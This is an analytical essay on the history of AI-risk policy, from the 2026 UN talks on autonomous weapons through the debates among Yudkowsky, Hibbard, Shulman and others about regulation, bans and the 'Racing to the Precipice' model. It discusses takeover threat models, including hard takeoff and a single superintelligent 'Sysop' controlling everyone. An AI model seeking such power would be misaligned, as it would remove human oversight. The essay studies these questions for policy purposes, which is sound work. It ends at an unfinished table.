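1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon the draft described a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. That night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
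4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, governments were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press reported the same result in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Experts will spend two more years on the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that governments have agreed for the first time to write something, but they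 have yet to settle whether it will prohibit anything, or what.

Russia was the main obstacle. Diplomats said it deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegation looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The American compromise would still have been weak, since in October the United States suggested spending five years on a non-binding document. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that in September American and Russian delegates removed from an expert report a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. That requirement was close to what Article 36 had wanted in 2013.

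The CCW's consensus rule helps explain why talks started quickly but have progressed slowly since. Every member could easily accept a discussion, but a ban needs the consent of the countries most interested in building the weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* listed the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of the proposed approach. China says it will support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe, which allows it to wait indefinitely.

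Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that treaties can take as little as 15 months. Such a treaty could set a standard that influences countries outside it. It would bind the many governments that may soon be able to buy autonomous weapons cheaply, but probably not the countries that lead in making them. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine.

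## What arguments did AI-risk groups give against regulation?

The Singularity Institute did not ask for any laws while Sharkey and his colleagues were asking governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave most of its reasons in a 2001 design document, a 2003 argument with Hibbard and a 2008 book chapter. By 2023 he wanted an international ban, although he still held several of the beliefs that had led him to oppose one.

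### Rules that would enforce the wrong design

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had a more specific reason than contempt for politicians to predict that rules from Congress would be "completely unworkable", the phrase Hibbard quoted. Almost everyone he heard discuss AI safety wanted to restrain the machine with commands it could never break, like Asimov's laws. He called this the "adversarial attitude". People who hold it assume that an AI naturally wants to dominate, but he thought humans have that wish only because of how they evolved. He also thought that if an AI ever stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost, whatever commands they had given it.

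Yudkowsky wanted a machine that could correct its own goals. If its programmers described human welfare badly, for example, the AI could later notice and fix the mistake, because it would treat their description as evidence of what they meant. A legislator focused on restraint would see this feature as a loophole and might forbid it, which would force every project to build the less safe machine. Hibbard's 2003 draft, which fixed a machine's only initial value by statute, was close to the kind of rule Yudkowsky had predicted.

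Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could enforce a good rule. An inspector can fairly easily check whether a nanotechnologist has encrypted a machine's blueprint, as the Foresight guidelines recommended, but would find it much harder to check whether programmers have been honest with themselves when explaining their motives to an AI. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which means dividing a program into largely independent parts. Programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that looks modular but isn't. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance.

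This is a good argument against writing a design into law. It is much weaker against other kinds of regulation, because a legislature can limit computing power, require companies to report accidents or make them pay for harm without having a theory of Friendliness. A guarantee is also a very high standard. Building codes prevent many collapses without guaranteeing that a building will stand.

Yudkowsky also considered a review board of eminent scientists. He conceded that the board could help without understanding the subject better than the best researchers, if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But he thought its harm to all the better projects would probably outweigh this benefit, and he preferred to trust "the selection process whereby the smartest researchers have the most advanced projects".

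Suppose there are ten leading projects, and the board knows less than nine of them do but more than the tenth. If a single unsafe AI can destroy the world, as Yudkowsky fears, the worst project matters far more than the average one, so he has a reason to want the board. He could do without it only if one of the best projects finished first and its AI then protected everyone from the rest.

He had some reason to expect this in 2001, because he thought safety would add little work. He predicted that a project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly. A project that needed 1,000 programmer-years would therefore need at most 100 more, and a careful team with better people could easily make up the difference. By the 2013 conversation at MIRI, he thought that safety required building the whole AI far more rigorously. If so, competition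 strongly favors careless projects.

### Why he expected a ban to backfire

Yudkowsky thought Joy's call for relinquishment assumed that humanity could act as a single "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he argued, it could more easily end world hunger. He wanted to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses, before he would believe that anyone could halt progress in computing.

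He also thought delay would make the problem worse. As computers become more powerful, people can replace understanding with brute force, so they need less insight to build an AI but just as much to make it Friendly. A ban that stopped law-abiding researchers but not chipmakers would therefore make AI feasible for countries that ignored the ban, then for smaller groups, then for "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually someone might create one by accident.

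He was right about the chips. In March 2001 he put the speed of a single chip at about a billion operations per second, doubling every couple of years. Doubling every two years until 2026 would make chips about 6,000 times as fast. Nvidia's B200, a specialized and expensive chip, is about 40,000 times as fast as the 2001 chip, even in the slower 64-bit arithmetic. But developers used the extra speed to train much larger systems, so the most capable AI is now harder for a hacker in a basement to build. The hacker may still manage it later, once other people have discovered how and the price has fallen.

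Yudkowsky used invented numbers to show how panic could mislead people. One policy has a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger, but otherwise leaves humanity with a 90 percent risk of extinction. Another carries a flat 20 percent risk. Frightened people may prefer the first policy because it offers a chance of complete safety, but its total risk is 0.95 x 0.90, or 85.5 percent. If the first policy were a ban, it would need more than about a 78 percent chance of success to be the better choice. That threshold depends heavily on the 20 percent risk assigned to the second policy, which roughly corresponds to Friendly AI in his thinking.

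His alternative was "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you want and helping it arrive sooner. Regulation achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass a law, whereas every donation to a Friendly AI project helps a little. This was an advantage for a small non-profit, but it also meant that the institute never had to test whether politicians would listen.

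### Six disagreements with Hibbard

On May 10, 2003, in a message that Hibbard kept on his website, Yudkowsky told him that his politics depended on a very different model of AI. He listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all:

1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify the short-term goals of their users.
2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory.
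3. AIs improve gradually and at about the same rate, so there is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI.
4. It is easy to give an AI any morality one likes.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. The public and the owners of AI want different settings, officials can understand those settings, and getting the right ones is worth more than any competence lost by involving officials.

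Hibbard answered the next day that he had never said some of this. He said he expected intelligent machines to understand the long-term effects of their actions, and that he had not claimed safe AI would be easy. About takeoff, he asked, "Where did this come from?" and said his book discussed how to train young AIs. His reply left unclear how suddenly he thought they might improve.

They did disagree about hardware. Hibbard thought power depended on both computers and algorithms, and that rich organizations would have both because important algorithms had never stayed secret for long. His prediction has held up well. Google published the design behind today's language models, and the most capable ones come from developers with very many chips.

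Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people build AI by brute force without understanding it. His concern has held up well too, since developers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they understand only part of what those numbers do.

Hibbard pointed to nuclear power to argue that officials could judge an AI design. Government workers regulate reactors, and Americans had used the democratic process to stop building new ones when they doubted that reactors were safe. But nuclear inspectors can rely on well-understood physics, while in 2003 nobody in or out of government knew what a safe superintelligence would look like. Today's evaluators mostly test what a model does, because neither they nor its developers can read its goals from its design. Governments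 can hire capable people, as Hibbard said, but Yudkowsky was right that those people may be unable to tell whether a design is safe.

Yudkowsky's last point concerns a tradeoff between sharing the benefits of AI widely and producing a safe AI at all. To use invented numbers, suppose a private project has a 50 percent chance of producing a safe AI and would share half the benefits with the public, while regulators would make it share everything. Without regulators, the public can expect 25 percent of the possible benefits. The public is better off with regulators if they reduce the chance of success to 40 percent, but worse off if they reduce it to 20 percent. Yudkowsky thought the loss of competence would be large and there would be hardly any conflict over benefits. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented all humanity,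 and that anyone that capable would understand why people should cooperate.

The argument about cooperation is unconvincing. The physicists who best understood nuclear fission built bombs for rival governments. Voters can also understand the difference between an AI built for profit and one built for military victory.

A more recent example partly supports both men. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes Elon Musk's stated plan to make Grok, his company's AI, into a superintelligence that values truth and would keep humans alive because they are useful for producing it. The owner of a very large computing center is thus choosing what the machine will value, as Hibbard feared. Yudkowsky considers the plan groundless and expects such a machine to kill everyone, including its owner.

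In 2003 he also explained that his concern was AIs that "go FOOM", his expression for a hard takeoff. If powerful organizations owned programs that affected society but could not rapidly improve themselves, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". This supports Goertzel's view that the disagreement was largely about speed.

So far, AI has improved over years and several companies have stayed fairly close in capability, which looks more like the gradual scenario that Yudkowsky rejected. But he was predicting what would happen once an AI could do most AI research itself, and researchers still disagree about how fast it would then improve.

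### Democracy's "known bugs"

Hibbard's other complaint was that the institute ignored the political process. On May 29, in an exchange that Hibbard also kept, Yudkowsky replied that "there is no divine right of democracy". He thought a mandate made an elected government more confident but no more knowledgeable. He said that democracy had "known bugs", and that people who felt authorized by the voters would lack the humility to survive the singularity.

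The danger Yudkowsky described is real, but it isn't limited to voters. He opened his 2006 draft of the book chapter by warning that people decide too early that they understand AI. A small team that believes it has solved Friendliness can make the same mistake, and nobody can vote it out. Hibbard agreed that governments were fallible, and claimed only that unsafe AI was certain without a political movement. He later accused Yudkowsky of "contempt for government regulation".

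Democracies usually correct mistakes after people notice them. If a rule about car brakes turns out to be dangerous, some people die and the legislature changes it. This works only if society survives the mistake, so Yudkowsky's case against democratic control also depends partly on a hard takeoff.

His own plan would have given an AI far more power than any regulator has. In 2001 he expected a successful Friendly AI to become a "Sysop", a single operating system for the solar system that would stop anyone from harming anyone else. In the same document, he objected to regulation, arguing that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly. He answered that his programmers would not rule anyone, because the AI would decide for itself whether a Sysop was a good idea, and that it would lack the human tendency to abuse power. But everyone outside the project would still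 have to trust that the design worked.

### Everyone, a majority or a small group

Yudkowsky (2008) gave his most systematic argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the chapter whose draft had used Hibbard's work as an example of technical failure. He sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate:

- **Everyone:** one person who refuses can defeat the plan. Halting a technology worldwide is usually in this group, and he thought such plans were impossible.
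- **A majority:** most legislators, voters or countries have to act. Slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires this.
- **A small group:** enough talent and money in one place can do the job. He put speeding up a desirable technology here.

He thought a majority strategy could succeed but would take decades, since people have to build a movement and defeat its opponents. He warned that many movements fail and that history books mostly record the ones that changed something. Raising $100 million was hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through a worldwide political change.

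Which strategy works depends on what one AI can do. Suppose 100 projects build powerful AIs and a law makes 99 of them safe. If the safe ones can contain the unsafe one, the law has worked. Yudkowsky accepted this, and suggested that legislators might require researchers to publish their safety strategies, as California now requires of the largest developers, or penalize researchers whose AIs caused damage. If the unsafe AI can kill everyone despite the other 99, the law has failed. But if the first superintelligent AI is safe and can stop all the later ones, the law is unnecessary, because it is enough for one team to succeed once.

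Yudkowsky thought this "first-mover effect" was the most likely case. He pointed out that humans are only slightly different from chimpanzees, but we crossed some threshold first and now control almost everything. He expected a superintelligence to gain physical power very quickly. In 2001 he wrote that an AI able to solve protein folding (how a chain of amino acids takes its shape) could develop nanotechnology about as fast as laboratories could make custom DNA and proteins. In the 2008 chapter he imagined this taking roughly a week.

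Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting single proteins' shapes in 2020, but nanotechnology did not follow. This is some evidence that he underestimated the remaining steps. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because AlphaFold could not design molecular machines or order anything from a laboratory.

Yudkowsky admitted that AI might never improve suddenly, but argued that preparing for a sudden jump was still safer. People who had worked on the hard technical problem could switch to making most AIs Friendly if progress turned out to be slow, whereas people who had planned for slow progress would have no time left to switch if AI improved suddenly.

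Here he overlooks his own estimate of how long a majority strategy takes. A movement that needs decades cannot wait until everyone knows that progress is gradual. To be ready in time, it would have had to start in 2008, alongside the technical research. The alternative is also no longer cheap, because developers of the most capable AI now spend billions of dollars on chips, and $100 million would not pay for a serious attempt to build a superintelligence first.

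His conclusion depended on several premises all being true. One was a hard takeoff, since governments would otherwise have time to learn from mistakes. Another was that dangerous AI would not need huge computing centers, which inspectors could find. A further premise was that conflicts of interest mattered no more than errors, since the public would otherwise have a reason to fight over who controlled the machine.

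### Why he came to want a ban

As late as 2022, Yudkowsky was telling people who hoped for policy solutions to start with something easier, such as a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. In March 2023, he called in *TIME* magazine for governments to stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely. He wanted them to track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power used to train an AI, with no exception for armed forces. The cap would fall as training methods became more efficient.

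MIRI made policy and public communication its main work the following year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book argues that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The last chapters argue for international coordination, according to a reader's summary in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*.

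Yudkowsky's loss of faith in technical solutions probably explains most of the change. According to Lawfare's review of the book, by 2022 he expected humanity to fail to find good enough methods for steering an AI's goals. His comparison from 2001 now favors a ban. Suppose the risk of extinction is 99 percent if AI development continues or a ban fails. A ban with only a 5 percent chance of removing the danger reduces the total risk to about 94 percent. In 2001, a failed ban was terrible because it might spoil a good alternative. If there is no good alternative, a failed ban does much less harm. Yudkowsky told one critic that he was still not very optimistic about policy but saw nothing else left to try.

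The ban also avoids his objection to Hibbard's draft. His organization's draft treaty would gather the specialized chips for training and running large AIs into a limited number of computing centers under international supervision. Inspectors would only have to find and count chips, and no official would need to decide whether a machine had good values. The objection applies again when someone proposes to lift the ban, because officials must then judge whether a design is safe.

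The book suggests a very low limit on unsupervised computing, about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 8x10^15 operations per second, roughly eight times Hibbard's threshold. At full speed, they would take about 40 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If better methods let people train an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computation, the same chips would take less than five months. Yudkowsky's old argument about progress therefore still applies in a weaker form, as a reason to keep lowering the limit.

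In 2008, Yudkowsky thought a worldwide halt needed everyone's cooperation. Large facilities change that, because if inspectors can find them, a few powerful countries can enforce a halt on the rest. He said openly that enforcement might mean destroying an illegal computing center with a conventional airstrike if diplomacy failed, even one in North Korea, which he believed had about 50 nuclear bombs. He expected that North Korea would not retaliate with them because it would not survive the response, but governments would be taking an enormous risk by relying on that judgment.

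His main precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2001 he had said he would not believe in a ban on AI until the world abolished these weapons. He now argues that many people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting the bomb, and that the United States and the Soviet Union prevented this by cooperating despite their hostility. This shows that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. But nine countries have nuclear weapons, including North Korea. If a single superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a ban on AI that worked only as well as the limits on nuclear weapons would fail.

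Governments might have a stronger reason to obey a ban on superintelligence than a ban on nuclear weapons, since a country can use a nuclear weapon to threaten others but would gain nothing from a machine that killed its own population. But governments would first have to believe that superintelligence would kill their populations. Lawfare's reviewer thought the book had not proved its central claim.

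### What he kept and what he dropped

In 2001, Yudkowsky expected lawmakers to reject his ideas in favor of fantasies about robots. His opinion improved after he talked to some politicians, and he wrote that some were much more sensible than the libertarian books he read as a young man had led him to expect. When supporters of a national ban on new data centers asked him what he thought, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting the chips to countries without similar regulations, though one proposal is little evidence about how a legislature will vote.

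His opinion of AI developers changed in the opposite direction. He now thinks competition selects founders who cannot see the difficulties. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quoted him as saying that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest, that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, and that the law should treat them all alike.

| Belief | Yudkowsky, 2001–2008 | Yudkowsky by 2026 | Evidence in 2026 |
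|---|---|---|---|
| AI may improve very suddenly | Thought it likely | Still thinks it may happen | Disputed; progress so far has taken years |
| One unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone | Believed it | Still believes it | No direct test is possible in advance |
| Error is a greater danger than conflicting interests | Believed it | Still believes it | Disputed; owners do choose different values for their AIs |
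| The ablest and most careful researchers will lead | Relied on it | Dropped it | Developers with the most chips lead, and nobody has shown a reliable way to control a superintelligence |
| Cheap hardware will defeat a ban | Believed it | Dropped it, provided the ban comes soon | Training the most capable AI needs very large facilities, but finished models can run on far less |
| Nations cannot unite behind a ban | Believed it | Dropped it | No such treaty exists |

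He also changed his mind about frightening the public. In 2001 he feared that a public panic would produce bad laws, and he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that any group opposed to AI would describe only realistic dangers. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for the 2025 book, advises campaigners to discuss extinction openly rather than hide it behind concerns about jobs, bioterrorism or data centers' water use, because people notice dishonesty.

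Yudkowsky has said less about what would lead legislators to pass his law. In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to Yudkowsky's April post, Kuperman (2026) argued that politicians rarely act on an issue unless it threatens their reelection. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remained illegal under federal law. The government did not ban chrysotile asbestos until 2024, decades after doctors knew that it caused cancer. Kuperman expected action on AI to be even harder to win, because the industry's supporters had pledged huge sums to influence elections. He wanted people who feared AI to support their own candidates, and proposed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for president.

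Commenters doubted that Moskovitz could win and pointed out that several groups were already lobbying politicians. MIRI cannot campaign for candidates because American law forbids charities like it from doing so. But anyone who wants a law will find Kuperman's basic argument hard to avoid, and Hibbard had already made it to Yudkowsky in 2003.

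## What else explains the low uptake?

While Yudkowsky was arguing that worldwide political action was too hard, a colleague at the Singularity Institute was studying arms control. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, noted that several people had called for regulation to slow AI down. Their opponents expected countries to compete with one another and defeat any such rules, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman wanted to know how far that comparison held. (LessWrong's wiki lists Stuart Armstrong as co-author, but only Shulman's name is on the abstract.)

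Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then published a fuller outline. They were not very worried about robot weapons, because a country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with nuclear bombs. But an intelligence explosion could speed up invention so much that a lag of a few months would leave a country many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. Gaps of several years are normal. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

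Shulman and Armstrong concluded that governments had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from nuclear treaties. The world has lived with new nuclear powers because deterrence is fairly stable, but an intelligence explosion in any country could endanger everyone, by accident or by conquest. A treaty on AI would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country, and a government that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. They thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of a very high risk in the near future. They saw more hope in agreements that slowed the race and shared the benefits, perhaps with early AI systems helping to enforce them.

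A reader asked whether a race between corporations deserved consideration too. It did, since companies now build the most capable AI.

In 2012 Muehlhauser began a series of posts on strategy. His introduction, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, listed 25 questions, three of which were directly about institutions: how to reduce the risk of an arms race, how safety researchers should deal with governments and corporations, and how hard it would be to stabilize the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly.

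Someone from FHI replied in the comments that they wanted contact with policymakers, but thought attempts to stop the construction of dangerous AIs were unlikely to succeed. They thought helping companies make their AIs safer might work. They also doubted that anyone would finish a Friendly AI in time, but the alternatives they preferred, an AI that only answers questions and the emulation of human brains, were technical projects too. Doubting Friendly AI therefore did not necessarily lead people to favor regulation.

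### The survey's verdict

Sotala and Yampolskiy took institutions more seriously. Kaj Sotala worked at MIRI, and their survey of responses to AGI, which first appeared in 2013, sorted the proposals into three groups:

- **Societal proposals:** do nothing, integrate AGIs into society, regulate research, enhance human abilities, or relinquish AGI.
- **External constraints:** restrict what an AGI can do, for example by confining it.
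- **Internal constraints:** design an AGI so that it behaves safely of its own accord.

Goertzel's AI Nanny did not fit neatly. They mentioned it under mass surveillance, but discussed it with the internal designs.

The chapter on regulation included proposals that had attracted little attention. Richard Posner, an American judge, wanted a federal board to review dangerous scientific projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested an organization that would fund safe AGI the way venture capitalists fund companies and drop teams that made no significant progress. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought Wilson's treaty was possibly the most detailed proposal so far.

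They were "generally supportive of regulation", although they did not know which kind would work best. Governments had successfully regulated many technologies internationally, and an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They also questioned McGinnis's claim that people could easily develop AGI in secret, and this objection has held up well. They noted that advanced research usually needs major investment, which even modest surveillance might detect.

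They still expected little regulation soon, because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. Developers who shared that opinion might obey only the letter of a rule, and companies would lobby to change it.

They had less hope for plans to integrate AGIs into society. Safe AGIs would have to police the dangerous ones, since humans would eventually be too weak to do it. Such a plan needs a solution to the technical problem of making AGI safe, and a takeoff slow enough for the safe AGIs to keep up. The two long-term approaches they found most promising, teaching an AGI human values and giving it a humanlike mind, were both technical. They saw regulation mainly as a medium-term measure.

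### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed the worry about arms races mathematically. FHI, which Nick Bostrom directed, published the paper, and Shulman contributed as a research fellow at MIRI, so both of the main AI-risk organizations had a part in it.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

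Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams adjust their precautions until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable any team is, including itself. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. In the half of cases it would have won anyway, it has added 0.01 to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. Lowering safety therefore benefits the team whenever *s* is above 0.5. Both teams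 keep lowering it until *s* reaches 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

If each team instead learns its own capability but not its rival's, in equilibrium it sets its safety at half its capability. A team with the highest possible capability, 1, still chooses 0.5, but every weaker team takes fewer precautions than it would if it didn't know its capability. The more capable of two random teams has an average capability of two-thirds, so the winner's safety averages one-third and the risk of disaster rises to 67 percent.

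If both teams have full information, the leader only has to stay ahead of the other team. It can choose a safety level equal to its lead, which also averages one-third, so the risk is again 67 percent.

The same formulas give the risk for other cases, all with µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
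| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility makes every case safer, and more teams make every case in the table more dangerous. When µ is higher, winning depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Extra teams can then make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. With µ = 2, two hostile teams that know neither team's capability would take full precautions.

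Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between countries and groups, merging teams into joint projects, and considering agreements to take more care than the teams would at equilibrium. These measures are institutional, which is evidence against the claim that the organizations proposing them cared only about technical ones.

The result about information complicates arms control, because inspectors have to find out how far each project has got, and if rivals learn this too, they may take more risks. But keeping everything secret makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged.

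The model has no regulator. If someone could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.8, the risk could not exceed 20 percent in any row of the table, whatever the teams knew or felt about one another. The model also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly, but overconfident teams would take fewer precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which still cites the model, mentions a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

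A little experimental evidence now suggests that real people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that paid more immediately but accumulated risk. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The experimenters attributed unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behavior, fear of falling behind and participants' attitudes to risk. Participants endangered only their own payoffs, so the experiment can't show how people would act with everyone's lives at stake.

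Other researchers dispute that racing is rational. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, governments could have a selfish reason not to race, and a treaty would require them to give up less.

### Money

None of this work led the Singularity Institute to campaign for a law or a treaty before 2014. Most of the evidence about why comes from participants describing themselves or their opponents, and people can be wrong about their own motives.

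The simplest explanation is that the institute was poor and hardly in a position to negotiate a treaty. It was small enough that a $100,000 gift from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, marked a turning point in February 2006. It had no published strategic plan until 2011, and in early 2012 it expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers that year than in the previous 11 years combined.

But a small budget would have limited all of the institute's work, so it doesn't explain why the institute did so little to argue for regulation in particular. From 2006 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which brought it into contact with influential people in business and universities. It could have used some of that access to argue for regulation. Hibbard had no organization, and Sharkey campaigned against robot weapons with three other academics, though governments did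 not agree to talks until Human Rights Watch joined the campaign.

Donors may have influenced the institute's priorities, but without records of what they asked for, this is mostly a guess. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as another major supporter. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which now campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so he may not fit the expectation that rich technology founders dislike regulation.

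### Libertarians

Hibbard blamed politics. In 2005 he wrote that transhumanism, the movement to improve humans through technology, included "a strong libertarian component" whose members saw any regulation of biotechnology or superintelligence as interference with their rights.

Hibbard had been quarreling with these people for two years, so he was not a neutral witness, but there is some support for his claim from the other side. Yudkowsky later admitted that libertarian books had given him too low an opinion of politicians, and Goertzel wrote that he hated bureaucracies. *AI Risk and Opportunity* includes a question, collected at a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, about whether people could do Friendly AI research on a "seastead", a settlement floating outside any country's territory. The idea of seasteads was popular with libertarians, and Thiel had helped to fund its promoters.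 The FHI commenter thought the question irrelevant, because a government worried enough about AI to care where the research happened would already be taking the danger seriously.

Transhumanists did not all think alike, however. James Hughes, a prominent transhumanist who had proposed detectors for machine minds in 2007, wanted state agencies and international cooperation to regulate AGI much as they had regulated earlier technologies. Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, helped write the paper that recommended agreements between rival teams. Libertarian views probably made some people less willing to consider regulation, but they can't explain the low uptake across the whole field.

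### Fear of starting a race

People who believed that superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power had a reason not to tell governments about it. Shulman and Armstrong argued that states that took AI's potential seriously and distrusted their rivals would have strong incentives to push research forward and control it themselves. People campaigning for a treaty have to convince officials that the technology is powerful before they can convince them to give it up, and officials might accept only the first point.

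This is a reasonable fear, but there is little direct evidence that it kept anyone from lobbying. The institute did hold back technical work, publishing almost none of its research from 2005 to 2007, partly because it did not want to help careless builders. It was much more open about the danger itself, which it publicized through conferences, essays and a popular blog. The FHI commenter saw little advantage in restricting discussion of most open problems and even thought the military should develop AI ahead of companies and universities, if possible. This person's concern about publicity was that AI risk would look like a subject for cranks.

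### Two groups of researchers

A better-supported explanation is that many people who knew how to draft codes and lobby diplomats did not take superintelligence seriously. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about it an "imprudent pastime" because it distracted people from more immediate threats. Another philosopher, Alfred Nordmann, argued that people have a limited supply of ethical concern and should not waste it on unlikely futures.

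Sotala and Yampolskiy replied by comparing AGI with asteroids. A fairly pessimistic estimate is one civilization-threatening impact every 100,000 years, or about a 0.1 percent chance per century. Most people agree that asteroids are worth studying even at those odds, and the two thought AGI was considerably more likely than that to arrive within a century.

The neglect was mutual. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that two separate communities were studying how machines should make moral decisions, one concerned with AGI and the other with current applications. Yet their own survey left out much of machine ethics, which they considered too focused on narrow AI, and most discussions of military robots, because these dealt with the special case of safety on the battlefield. A reader who relied on the survey as an overview of the field would have learned little about the weapons campaign, even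 though it was then bringing governments into talks.

This is stronger evidence than a remark about someone's politics, since the separation shows in what people read and cited. But it doesn't explain why the separation arose. The AI-risk organizations might have sought out lawyers and campaigners sooner if they had wanted laws.

### Unfinished proposals

The last possible explanation is that nobody offered the AI-risk organizations a proposal worth adopting. LessWrong's wiki criticized advocates of regulation as vague, and Sotala and Yampolskiy said that Hibbard called for international regulation without going into much detail.

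Sotala and Yampolskiy's description of Hibbard's 2005 essay was fair, but his 2003 draft law was far more detailed. They cited eight of his works but not the draft law, which was an email to a mailing list, where few people would look for a legislative proposal. His proposals therefore seemed vague partly because the detailed one was poorly published.

The proposals had serious gaps, especially on enforcement abroad. But Friendly AI was at least as incomplete, and the Singularity Institute took this as a reason to hire researchers. It could have treated the gaps in arms control the same way, as Shulman did. If people fill gaps only in the plans they already favor, the gaps in other plans are more a result of neglect than a cause of it.

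Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a similar complaint in a December 2022 essay, in which she urged people worried about AI to think about slowing it down. She recalled years of conversations in which people dismissed the idea almost at once. She satirized them as believing they might build a godlike machine that would save the world, but thinking it unrealistic to persuade other people not to build a dangerous one. She pointed out that societies had slowed several valuable technologies, including nuclear power.

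Grace's account is useful because she knew these people well, but she was also trying to change their minds, and she was writing nine years after the period. Her account fits the documents from before 2014 fairly well. They contain careful arguments about whether particular technical plans could work, but several dismiss political plans in a few sentences.

### Did they neglect policy because they expected a hard takeoff?

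Goertzel suggested in 2003 that expectations about speed explained much of the quarrel with Hibbard, and those expectations did matter to Yudkowsky's argument. But people's views about speed did not match their views about regulation as closely as this explanation requires.

| Who | Expected speed | View of regulation or treaties |
|---|---|---|
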